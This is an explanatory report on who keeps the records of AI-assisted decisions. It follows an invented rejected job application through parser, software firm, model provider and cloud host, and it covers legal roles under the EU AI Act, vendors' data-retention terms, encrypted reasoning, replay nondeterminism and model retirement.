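# Who keeps the records of AI decisions: model providers, deployers and the gaps between them

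## The companies behind one AI decision

When an AI system takes part in a decision about a person, the evidence left behind can include the text the system received, the instructions it ran under, the model version, the reply, and what someone then did with the reply. Usually several companies share the work of training the model, writing the software and making the decision. An organisation that wants to use a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text) seldom trains one. It pays to use another company's model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another over the internet, or it buys software from a firm that does this on its behalf. Each company then has only part of the evidence, provided it kept that part.

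In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to chart how these companies depend on one another. They started with 36 large model developers, gathered more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to identify the relationships. The resulting network contains about 9,700 organisations. That figure is rough because companies exaggerate in press releases and private deals don't appear. Coverage is also thickest around the big model companies, so an ordinary employer with a software subscription is probably missing. But the map does include the kind of chain that matters here. ByteDance reached OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, and IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, so IBM's client is two companies away from the model it relies on.

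### A rejected application

In an invented but ordinary case, a payroll clerk with eight years' experience applies for a job that asks for five. The employer sorts several hundred applications with a screening tool from a software firm. The tool sends each CV to a language model that a third company runs, and the model gives the clerk 42 out of 100. The employer has set the pass mark at 60. A recruiter rejects everyone below it in a single batch, and the clerk gets a rejection email the same evening.

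The clerk was qualified. Something went wrong between the upload and the email, and nobody at any of the three companies noticed.

In hiring, a single AI decision often already involves more than one company. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reports over 250 commercial AI tools for human resources and describes screening systems that combine parts from several vendors.

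### The path of the request

The clerk uploads a PDF to the employer's careers page. A small program called a parser first turns the PDF into plain text and fields such as job titles and dates. The software firm either wrote the parser or bought it from another vendor.

Next the tool adds the system prompt, stored instructions that go to the model with every request and that applicants never see. The software firm writes most of it, and the employer fills in the hiring criteria on a settings page. The tool also fetches documents about the vacancy, perhaps the full job description and a scoring guide. These belong to the employer, but the software firm's search function selects which ones reach the model.

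The software firm's server then calls the model, sending the CV text, the instructions and the documents in one request. The firm has chosen the model and a few settings, but it can't inspect what happens after the request is sent. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that a model offered as a service stays on its provider's infrastructure and under its provider's control, whatever products customers build on it. A cloud host such as Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud may resell access to the model, in which case a fourth company has handled the request. The model may also change between applications. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) note in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that companies revise their leading models without publishing a schedule in advance, so the model that scores an applicant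 in June may differ from the one that scored the clerk in March.

The model company may screen requests and replies for prohibited content, and the software firm may run its own checks, such as one that removes any remark about a candidate's age. The recruiter then sees the score and a two-sentence summary. The employer alone sets the threshold of 60 and rejects the candidate.

Suppose the parser dropped the second page of the CV, which listed six of the candidate's eight years of experience. The model then gave a reasonable score for someone with two years' experience. The threshold worked as the employer intended, and the recruiter trusted the list. The parser's small error led to a rejection because each later step used the previous step's output without checking it.

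Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this kind of build-up a cascade. They took no measurements, but illustrate it with a thought experiment in which an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the combined text as a crisis, and the process ends with a formal report. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a similar effect in hiring, where a parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's threshold can each look unbiased in isolation but still discriminate when combined.

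The route can also change from one request to the next. A reply from one service may determine which service runs next, and the route varies even more with AI agents, which are systems that choose their own tools as they work. Cobbe and colleagues observed that the full list of companies involved may become clear only after the outcome.

### Which company is the provider?

People in the software industry, American officials and EU lawyers use the same few words for different companies, so the terms need definitions. A *model provider* trains a model and offers it through an API, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. A *system provider*, here the software firm, builds an AI system and markets it under its own name. A *deployer*, here the employer, uses an AI system under its own authority.

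In the industry, "AI provider" generally means the model company, but the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines the term more broadly. Under the definition reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and fit into many different systems. The software firm is therefore the provider of a system, and the model company is the provider of a model. The law firm CMS likewise notes in *General-purpose AI models* that these can be separate companies with obligations at each level. When the Act places a duty on the provider of a recruitment system, that duty falls on the software firm, not on a model company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the software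 firm is the place to look for the records.

"Deployer" also has more than one meaning. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) uses it for the firm that integrates a model into a service, which in the clerk's case would be the software firm. Under the Act, the deployer is the employer.

Recruitment is one of the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, its most heavily regulated category short of an outright ban, although the rules for those uses will apply only from 2 December 2027. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), adding a human reviewer does not by itself lower the classification. Angene (2026) writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that an employer's tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even where a person makes the final choice.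 The clerk's score plainly had that influence. Where several components jointly influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would assess them as a single system, so that nobody can avoid the rules by splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts. The law may therefore treat the work of four or five companies as one system.

The same rejection can come out of two other arrangements, and the roles move.

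| Role | Employer buys the tool from a software firm | Employer builds the tool itself | Model company sells the finished tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model company | Model company | Model company |
| System provider | Software firm | Employer | Model company |
| Deployer | Employer | Employer | Employer |

In the middle column, the employer's developers write the system prompt and call the API. The Act covers systems that an organisation puts into service for its own use, so the employer is both system provider and deployer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law-firm blog post, gives almost the same example, an organisation that creates its own agent for sifting CVs. The employer handles everything except the model call in-house, which should make the evidence easier to assemble, but there is no specialist supplier to think of keeping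 it.

In the last column, the model company sells the finished tool and holds both provider roles. This is clear when the tool is a dedicated recruitment product, but less so when it is a general chatbot that a recruiter uses for CVs. Under the draft guidelines, a company that presents such a chatbot as suitable for almost any use is taken to intend the high-risk uses too, even if its terms of service exclude them, when its marketing suggests otherwise. DLA Piper (2026), Angene's law firm, observes that many sellers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing, and thinks the Commission may have set a standard that is hard for them to meet. If the seller has consistently excluded recruitment, an employer that uses the product for it anyway may legally become the system provider.

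### Record, documentation, explanation

A *decision record* is everything stored about one particular output and what people did with it. For the clerk, the record would contain the CV as the parser passed it on, the system prompt in force that day, the documents the tool fetched, the model version and settings, the reply before and after filtering, the threshold, and the name of the recruiter who pressed the button. Companies differ a good deal in how long they keep any of this.

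Companies also publish or hand over model cards and system cards, which describe in general terms what a model can do, how its developers tested it and where it tends to fail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as standardised disclosures and distinguishes them from traceability, the ability to reconstruct which configuration and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. The clerk's lawyer could learn from a system card that the model misreads long documents in a small percentage of tests, but not whether page two of this CV arrived.

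An explanation, by contrast, accounts for why the system produced its output. Suppose the tool's summary reads "limited payroll experience". That phrase belongs in the record because the system produced it, but it is misleading as an explanation. It accurately describes the text the model received, but that text was missing a page, and the description is false of the clerk. Cobbe and colleagues point out that explaining a model's workings does not account for the system around it. Equally, some faults in that system can be found without understanding the model, since a stored copy of the parsed text would immediately reveal the missing page.

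### Many hands

When many people together produce a result, it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to any one of them. Writers on accountability call this the problem of many hands, and it is older than AI. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996, when the typical case was a team that wrote a program using some components from other teams. Cobbe and colleagues argued in 2023 that the typical case had changed from a 1990s vendor shipping a finished product to what they call an algorithmic supply chain, in which each company keeps running its own component as a service and data flowing between the companies links the components.

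Their most useful idea here is the *accountability horizon*, the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. The software firm knows the employer and the model provider but may know nothing of a subcontractor behind either. The paper uses "accountability" to mean a relationship in which somebody gives an account to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. A company that cannot see the rest of its chain may not know whom it will have to answer to. It may therefore not know what information to keep or in what form, so a record can be missing even though nobody destroyed or hid it.

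The paper is conceptual and proposes no remedies, and some of its legal criticism is dated. It criticized the draft AI Act, under which a customer who repurposed a system could inherit duties that only the original developer could meet. The horizon it describes remains, but the final law, in the version on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, at least requires the system provider and whoever supplies the model to agree in writing on information and technical access.

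In 2026, Sharma and Molamohammadi extended the argument to hiring. They use the term "attribution convolution" for cases where an unfair pattern is visible but no party can identify the component that caused it. They add that vendors may not keep old model versions and employers may not log their settings. They also claim that even with full cooperation, no single party would see enough to audit the whole system. Their evidence, a literature review and a reading of three sets of rules, doesn't fully support that stronger claim. They themselves recommend logging the version active for each decision, the thresholds, the vendor's updates and any manual override. With that log, somebody could have found the clerk's missing page. Neumann and Singh give a better reason for caution, which is that components can interact so thoroughly that even a person who sees all of them can't tell which one caused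 the bad result. Good records help much more with establishing what happened than with establishing what caused it.

People have also long disagreed about who should answer for the outcome. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for views, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to focus on the organisations that use algorithms, arguing that they make the decisions that matter most to society. Other respondents pointed to the developers, who know things about their models that no customer can. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) favoured holding both responsible, with information flowing in both directions between developers and deployers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the regulated user primarily responsible, but lists reasons why that user may be unaware of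 a risk. A supplier may have withheld the information for commercial reasons or never known about the risk, or the risk may have arisen only when the components were combined. System providers are in a similar position one step up the supply chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that they depend on the model company's assurances about how its model behaves.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results. It requires nothing of vendors, who can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the others may have acted lawfully, because employers can fall outside the law's definitions. An audit summary is also very different from a record of a decision. Still, few employers posted reports under a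 law that places the whole duty on the party with the least access to the system.

A rejected clerk who wants to know what happened therefore needs to find out which company holds each part of the record, and whether a law or contract required that company to keep it. The next questions are harder: who can obtain the parts, and what they would prove together.

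## What each party records and for how long

The clerk's score came from one request to the model provider and one reply. That exchange and the steps on either side of it can create a dozen kinds of record, and no single company sees all of them. In the arrangement below, the software firm calls the model provider directly, on standard terms.

*Sampling settings* control how randomly the model chooses words. The *serving configuration* is the hardware and software that ran the model for a given request. *Hidden reasoning* is working text that the model writes before its answer. An *abuse copy* is a copy of requests and replies that the provider keeps for some weeks to check for misuse by customers.

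| Record | Who can see it | Who stores it by default | Who could store it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input (the CV) | Employer and software firm; the model provider sees only the parsed text | Employer (original file); model provider (parsed text, in the abuse copy) | All three |
| System prompt version | Software firm; model provider sees the text | Model provider, in the abuse copy | Software firm, model provider |
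| Retrieved documents | Employer and software firm; model provider sees the passages sent | Employer (originals); model provider (passages, in the abuse copy) | All three |
| Tool calls and results, such as a web search | Whoever runs the tool, and usually the software firm | Depends on the tool | Software firm, model provider, outside service |
| Sampling settings | Software firm, model provider | Software firm, in its current code | Software firm, model provider |
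| Exact model version | Model provider; software firm sees the name it asked for | Model provider, if anyone | Model provider; software firm (name only) |
| Serving configuration | Model provider | Model provider, if anyone | Model provider |
| Filter verdicts | Each company sees its own filter's results | Model provider, for its own filter | Each company, for its own filter |
| Hidden reasoning | Model provider; software firm may get a summary | Varies by provider and setting | Model provider (readable); software firm (summary or encrypted block) |
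| Raw output | Software firm, model provider | Model provider, in the abuse copy | Software firm, model provider |
| Output as shown | Software firm, employer | Whichever of them hosts the applicant database | Software firm, employer |
| Human action | Employer; software firm if the recruiter works in its tool | Employer | Employer, software firm |

The software firm is in the best position to keep a full record because it assembles the request and receives the reply. It could store nearly everything except the serving configuration and a readable version of the hidden reasoning, but the API doesn't require it to. If the firm saves only the score, the only copy of the parsed CV is the one the provider keeps to monitor for abuse and will soon delete.

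Even a careful log may not show which version of a model answered if it records a model name without a date. As of 6 November 2026, OpenAI listed some models under dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and others under undated names, such as gpt-6-astra.

### Default periods and customers' own logs

Retention periods depend on how the software firm accesses the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own models directly. Google sells Gemini through the Gemini API and through its cloud platform, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI). Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock host models from several companies.

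Anthropic gives its standard retention periods in *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Google covers the Gemini API in *Abuse monitoring* and *Data logging and sharing*. Its cloud platform has separate terms, in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and a page on how Google monitors for abuse there. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, spreads its terms over *Data retention*, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Microsoft describes its process without giving a number of days. The only figure for Azure is nearly two years old and comes from a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's help forum (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

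| Service | Copy of an ordinary request | If a safety filter flags the request | Customer's own stored copy or log |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API (6 Nov 2026) | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Responses API stores replies for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days (June 2026) | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years (June 2026) | Optional export to a monitoring service (10 Nov 2026) |
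| Gemini API | 55 days (Feb 2026) | Google employees may review it (Feb 2026) | On by default for some calls, for up to 55 days (late 2026) |
| Google Cloud, Gemini models | Temporary cache, up to 24 hours (29 Nov 2026) | Prompts for up to 90 days (23 Nov 2026) | Off by default (29 Nov 2026) |
| Azure | No stored copy for automated review (May 2026) | A sample for human review (May 2026); up to 30 days (Feb 2025) | Optional storage features (May 2026) |
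| Amazon Bedrock | None for Claude Opus 4.8; up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5.2 (23 Nov 2026) | Up to 30 days for most OpenAI models (4 Nov 2026) | Off by default (Sept 2026) |

As of 10 November 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models. But the same document calls 30-day retention "standard" in its instructions for changing the setting. The safest reading is that 30 days is the maximum, and that a software firm shouldn't count on Anthropic having a copy of an ordinary request even on day 2.

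Google Cloud's 90-day figure applies only to prompts, not replies, and only to customers on Google's standard online terms. A company with a negotiated master agreement is exempt by default. Large employers and their suppliers are the most likely to have such an agreement.

Copies kept for abuse monitoring are of little use to the customer, even while they exist. AWS warns that some models may still retain data for safety review when a developer turns off response storage, but the customer can't retrieve it. OpenAI can likewise keep two copies of data from its Responses API, one for abuse monitoring and one to continue the conversation. With a few exceptions, it keeps only the abuse-monitoring copy from its older Chat Completions interface. Two firms using the same OpenAI model may therefore have quite different records if their programmers chose different interfaces.

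A customer's own log is more useful. On AWS's Bedrock, it records the time, the account and user behind the call, the model's name, and the full text of the request and response. But the customer has to switch it on, and in September 2026 it covered only calls to one of Bedrock's endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests). Calls that a firm sent to the other endpoint were not logged, even with logging switched on.

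Google, by contrast, now turns logging on by default for the Gemini API's Interactions API, and for its Generate Content API in projects that customers create on or after 26 October 2026. Customers can shorten the 55-day retention period to 28, 14 or 7 days, or copy chosen logs into a dataset with no set expiry. A new software firm therefore gets a record without having to set one up, while a firm with an older project may have none.

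The provider keeps flagged requests longest, but its filters look for breaches of its usage policy, and a CV with a missing page doesn't breach it. Anthropic could still have a record of a suspected phishing attempt from last year but no record of the clerk's rejection, which looked like ordinary use.

### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the model provider does not store the content of requests and replies after processing them, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents it as a promise to customers who handle data such as health and financial records. Job applicants also benefit, because a CV contains an address, a work history and sometimes a photograph, and any extra copy could leak.

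Customers usually have to apply for zero data retention. OpenAI and Anthropic approve requests individually, and a developer's post on Google's forum, *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API*, describes an approval process for the Gemini API. Microsoft's nearest equivalent, modified abuse monitoring, stops the storage and human review of prompts, though automated checks may continue. On Bedrock, customers choose the setting themselves, and AWS then blocks any model that requires retention.

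The term "zero data retention" can mislead because the exceptions are wide. Some features can't work without storage. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests in bulk, keeps data for 29 days, and as of 10 November 2026 customers with zero data retention could still use it. A software firm scoring several hundred CVs overnight might choose a batch service. Anthropic would then hold the data for 29 days, while the firm told the employer in good faith that Anthropic stores nothing. OpenAI also stores data for features that its zero data retention arrangement doesn't cover, and keeps batch data until the customer deletes it.

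Flagged content is another exception. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years whatever the arrangement, and it retains the results of its safety classifiers (the programs that do the flagging) even when it stores no text. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Legal duties to preserve data, including court orders, can override deletion at any of these companies.

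Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30-day retention for the strongest models, which the company calls Covered Models, on every platform that offers them. By 10 November the list included Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the matching Mythos models. Anthropic can authorise exceptions. AWS said on 4 November that some large Bedrock customers have zero data retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. Anthropic calls 30 days a minimum, while AWS says "up to 30 days". The difference matters little to an abuse investigator, but a lawyer who requests records on day 29 would want to know whether they may already have been deleted.

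OpenAI has tried to avoid a similar requirement with a method called Private Safety Processing. Its existing checks look at one interaction at a time, so they can miss misuse that only becomes visible across several. Under the new method, the customer stores the content on infrastructure it controls, automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. OpenAI previewed the method in August 2026, and by 6 November its API documentation listed customer-controlled storage as a condition. Although it is a privacy measure, it requires the customer to keep text that it might otherwise have deleted.

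### Reasoning that the customer stores but cannot read

On Claude Fable 5.2 and several other Anthropic models, customers can't turn off the hidden reasoning that comes before an answer. In the clerk's case, the reasoning might have included a remark that the CV listed only two years of payroll work, which would have pointed an investigator to the parser.

The model provider's server has the full reasoning while it produces the reply, but the software firm does not receive it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, in its version of 25 November 2026, explained that customers can choose only between a summary written by a second model and an empty field, which is the default on Anthropic's newer models. Customers still pay for all of the original reasoning by the token, a small unit of text, so a bill can show that the model reasoned at length about a CV but not what it wrote.

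The provider also encrypts the full reasoning with a key it doesn't share, and sends the result along with the reply. The software firm receives a long string of characters that it can't read. Its program can save the string like any other data, and must return it unchanged if the conversation continues. The provider's server then decrypts the string and gives the original reasoning back to the model, which continues from there.

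*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains why providers send customers encrypted reasoning they can't read. The provider doesn't always keep a conversation open between requests, and under zero data retention it isn't supposed to store one, so the customer's program has to carry the whole conversation, including the part the provider wants to keep secret. The paper also reports that tests of the block Anthropic calls a "signature" found no digital signature in it.

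OpenAI does much the same. It offers encrypted reasoning for conversations it doesn't store, according to its API reference, which a developer quotes in the forum thread *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*. A sample reply in another thread, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, contains the encrypted string and a short readable summary.

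If the provider has deleted its own copy of the model's reasoning, the only surviving record may be an encrypted string held by a software firm that can't read it. The string is useful only if the provider still has the key and agrees to use it. The summary of the reasoning is easier to obtain, but a different model wrote it and may have left out something important.

### When a cloud host runs the model

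When a cloud host runs the model, the company that trained it may have no record. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own infrastructure, Azure, and does not share customers' prompts with OpenAI. If the clerk's score came through Azure, a request to OpenAI for the record would go to the wrong company.

The name of the cloud isn't always enough to tell which company handles the customer's data. As of 10 November 2026, Google Cloud offered one version of Claude managed by Google and another managed by Anthropic, and whichever company manages the version handles the data. On Amazon's cloud, AWS handles the data for Bedrock, while Anthropic handles it for a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS.

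A customer's data retention arrangement with a model provider does not carry over to a cloud company that hosts the model. As of 29 November 2026, Google by default keeps logs of prompts and replies for OpenAI's flagship models for up to 30 days. A customer that already has zero data retention with OpenAI must apply again for each Google Cloud project, and OpenAI decides the application even though Google holds the logs. Turning off response storage in the request, a setting also found in OpenAI's own API, does not produce zero data retention on Google Cloud.

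Terms can also change before the people relying on them notice. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS required customers to opt into a mode named "provider_data_share". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explained that this sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. By 23 November AWS had reversed the policy. It now keeps the data and does any human review itself, and shares nothing with Anthropic. Customers who chose the old mode in June can leave it in place, but it no longer causes any sharing. Anyone relying on that setting in a configuration file today would look for the record at Anthropic instead of AWS.

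It is unclear whether retained data leaves Google Cloud when a customer uses Fable 5 there. As of 23 November, Google told customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use the model, but Anthropic's documentation of 10 November says that retained data stays within the cloud provider's environment. A software firm using Fable 5 on Google Cloud would need written clarification from Google or Anthropic, preferably before an incident.

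### When an agent calls outside services

If the screening tool were an agent that also checked the clerk's payroll certificate with a professional register and looked up a former employer online, the model provider's terms would cover only part of that work. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that data sent to third-party tools is subject to the third party's own retention policy. Anthropic adds that website publishers may keep a record of the pages its tool fetches, even if the customer has zero data retention.

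Some of the provider's own tools also have their own retention periods. On Google's cloud platform, as of 29 November 2026, Google logs search queries for up to three days when a model uses Google Search to support its answer, and stores prompts and outputs for 30 days when a model uses Google Maps. Customers can't turn off storage in either case. Google keeps Deep Research agent sessions for seven days unless the customer deletes them sooner.

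Records of agents that run on the provider's servers can last much longer than records of plain requests. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its Managed Agents service until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI does the same with data from its agents endpoint. When the software firm runs the agent and its tools on its own machines, any evidence the firm saved stays there.

Someone still has to link the logs from separate components into a *trace*, which makes it possible to follow one request from start to finish. Anthropic offers a trial feature that sends records of individual steps to a monitoring service of the customer's choice, whose retention rules then apply. Such a trace could show that the agent queried the professional register at 14:02 and what answer came back. It couldn't show why the register gave a wrong answer, because the register's operator holds that record.

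### The clerk's application at day 1, day 31 and month 7

In the original case, with no agent or cloud host, suppose the software firm keeps its own request log for 90 days and the employer keeps applications for a year. Both periods are invented, and a contract could set others. The request was an ordinary text call, no filter flagged it, and the provider deletes its abuse-monitoring copy after 30 days.

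| Holder | Day 1 | Day 31 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer (deployer) | Original CV, job description, hiring criteria, score, summary, threshold, rejection | Same | Same |
| Software firm | Parsed CV, system prompt, retrieved passages, settings, model name, reply before and after filtering, any encrypted reasoning | Same | Current code and prompt, which may have changed since |
| Model provider, standard terms | Request, reply and filter results | Usage and billing data at most | Usage and billing data at most |
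| Model provider, zero data retention | Usage and billing data, perhaps filter results | Same at most | Same at most |

On day 31, someone can find the error by comparing the employer's PDF with the parsed text in the software firm's log, which is missing page two. By month 7, the parsed text no longer exists. The employer has a CV showing eight years of experience and a summary that reads "limited payroll experience". The mismatch suggests a mistake but doesn't show where it happened. The parser, the search function or the model could have caused it, and whether rerunning the request would help is a separate question.

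Zero data retention has a limited effect here because it removes the provider's copy during the first 30 days. After that, the provider has little under either arrangement. The effect is much larger if the software firm has no log, since the copy kept for abuse monitoring would then have been the only record of what the model received. Zero data retention also disables the storage that OpenAI's Responses API otherwise provides, so a firm that relied on that storage instead of its own log would have no copy of the exchange even on day 1.

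The outcome therefore depends on the software firm's 90-day retention period. If the firm had kept its log for a year, the answer would have been preserved with or without the provider's help. Without that log, the clerk would have needed an unlikely accident, such as one of Anthropic's safety filters flagging the request by mistake. In that case, Anthropic could still have the prompt and the reply in month 7, even under zero data retention.

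## What can be reconstructed after a harmful output

By month 7, the clerk's employer has a full CV, a summary that contradicts it and no record of the intermediate text. Running the CV through the tool again can't reliably show what happened the first time. The parser may have changed since March, the model may no longer be available, and even an unchanged model can give a different score when the system is busy.

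*Reconstruction* means determining what a system received, did and produced on one occasion, which investigators do mostly by retrieving stored records. *Replay* means running the same request again to see whether it produces the same output. *Attribution* means determining which component or step caused the output. Explaining why the model produced that output from that input is a separate task, and the hardest of the four.

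| Task | What it needs | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve what happened | Stored inputs, instructions, output and human action | Employer and software firm together; the model provider can retrieve only its own exchange, until it deletes its copy |
| Replay the request | The exact request, model and settings; for an identical result, also the same hardware, software and random numbers | Software firm alone for a rough rerun while the model is on sale; software firm and model provider together for an exact one |
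| Attribute the output to a step | A record of each step, and a way to rerun the process with one step changed | Software firm alone for the steps it runs; both for anything inside the model provider's service |
| Explain why the model produced it | The model's internal calculations and full reasoning | Nobody reliably; only the model provider has the access to try |

The reliability of a rerun depends on how much of the original request was stored. Suppose the software firm improved its parser in May without hearing about the clerk. If it uploads the PDF again in October, the new parser passes on both pages, the model gives a score of 78, and the firm may honestly tell the employer that it can't find a fault. To reproduce the mistake, it would need the text the model received in March, which it deleted after 90 days.

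With that text, the firm could run its own test by sending the faulty version and a corrected version to the model a few dozen times each and comparing the scores. If the faulty version scored around 42 and the corrected one around 78, the firm would have strong evidence that the missing page was the cause, without having to look inside the model.

### Why the same request can give different answers

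The firm would need a few dozen runs because one run proves little. A language model writes one token at a time. Each time, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so identical requests should produce identical replies, but often they don't.

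In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the problem to rounding and batching. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracting the large number gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting the large number from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model performs a huge number of additions for every token.

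Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that in ordinary use the same batch of requests on the same equipment gives exactly the same numbers every time. Many engineers had blamed varying outputs on the chip's parallel cores, which can finish in a different order each time, but calculating the next token normally involves no sum whose order depends on which core finishes first.

A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, so the size of the batch varies. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, known as kernels, split up their sums differently for large and small batches to keep all the cores busy. The clerk's request could therefore get very slightly different numbers depending on how many other people were using the server at the time. Usually this has no visible effect. But if the two most likely tokens are almost tied, a tiny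 difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then builds on a different word.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It set the temperature to 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

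The company then swapped in kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. These kernels are slower. In a separate test on a much smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some tuning, though this was early code. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced that SGLang, a program for running models, had built on the same method.

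Only the company that runs the model can install these kernels, so a software firm that uses the model through an API can't apply the fix. Even with the kernels, a different chip or software version may produce different numbers. An exact replay in October would need the hardware and software used in March, or replacements that round the same way.

A tool that returns only a two-digit score may still generate more than 102 tokens, because many current models produce a long stretch of hidden reasoning first. Two runs can therefore diverge before the score appears, even if their first 102 tokens are identical.

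Many requests also run above temperature 0, where the software picks tokens partly at random. A *seed* is a number that starts the random number generator, and reusing it repeats the same random draws. OpenAI added a seed setting to its Chat Completions interface in 2023 but promised only its best efforts at repeatable results. A seed can't guarantee them because it controls the random draws but not variation in the model's arithmetic. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, warns that an investigator who relies on temperature 0 and a fixed seed will misjudge how much the output varies when nothing has been changed.

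Replay is therefore more useful for estimating a range of scores. If the firm resends the stored request 50 times and the scores run from 38 to 45, 42 was an ordinary result for that input, and the input deserves a closer look. If they run from 35 to 75, the clerk was partly unlucky, and the employer's pass mark of 60 was deciding some cases more or less by chance.

### Retired models

Model providers withdraw old models to free up computing capacity. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is withdrawn. After that, requests to the model fail. Anthropic emails customers who use the model through its own API, but those who use it through a cloud platform have to check the dates themselves, since they can differ there. A model may therefore remain available on one platform after it has been withdrawn from another. This could give an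 investigator a little more time to replay the request, although the replay would run on a different company's equipment.

Notice of a model's retirement can be short compared with the life of a dispute. According to a table Anthropic published in 2026, the company announced the retirement of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 19 December 2025 and retired it on 19 February 2026. A firm that had scored an applicant with that model in mid-December had about two months to rerun the request on Anthropic's API. Anthropic gave longer notice for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, starting in October 2025, but still retired it a year after the date in its name.

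OpenAI labels its models active, deprecated or shut down, and those shut down no longer accept requests through the standard API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave developers using some older image models six months' warning, from 2 June to 1 December 2026. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces an email from OpenAI, gives three to six months' warning for a group of older models. One of them, a search model dated March 2025, was due to shut down on 23 July 2026.

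With a dated model name, the firm can at least request the same version until it is shut down. An undated name, or alias, may later point to a newer version. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working, and what it would point to, once OpenAI shut down the dated version, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, on 11 December 2026. Moving to the alias might keep a product running, but an investigator who reran an old request through the alias could be testing a different model without realising it.

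A provider can keep a model after retiring it. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, for the long term, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. It acknowledges that researchers lose access in the meantime. After retirement, the model provider may be the only company able to replay the clerk's request, while the software firm may be the only one that still has the request, so each would need the other's help.

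### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

While a model is still on sale, the company serving it may change it without changing its name. The company may *quantise* the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save money, or a fault may send requests to the wrong server. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the worst point affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also reports an openly documented swap, in which the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one on 29 January 2026.

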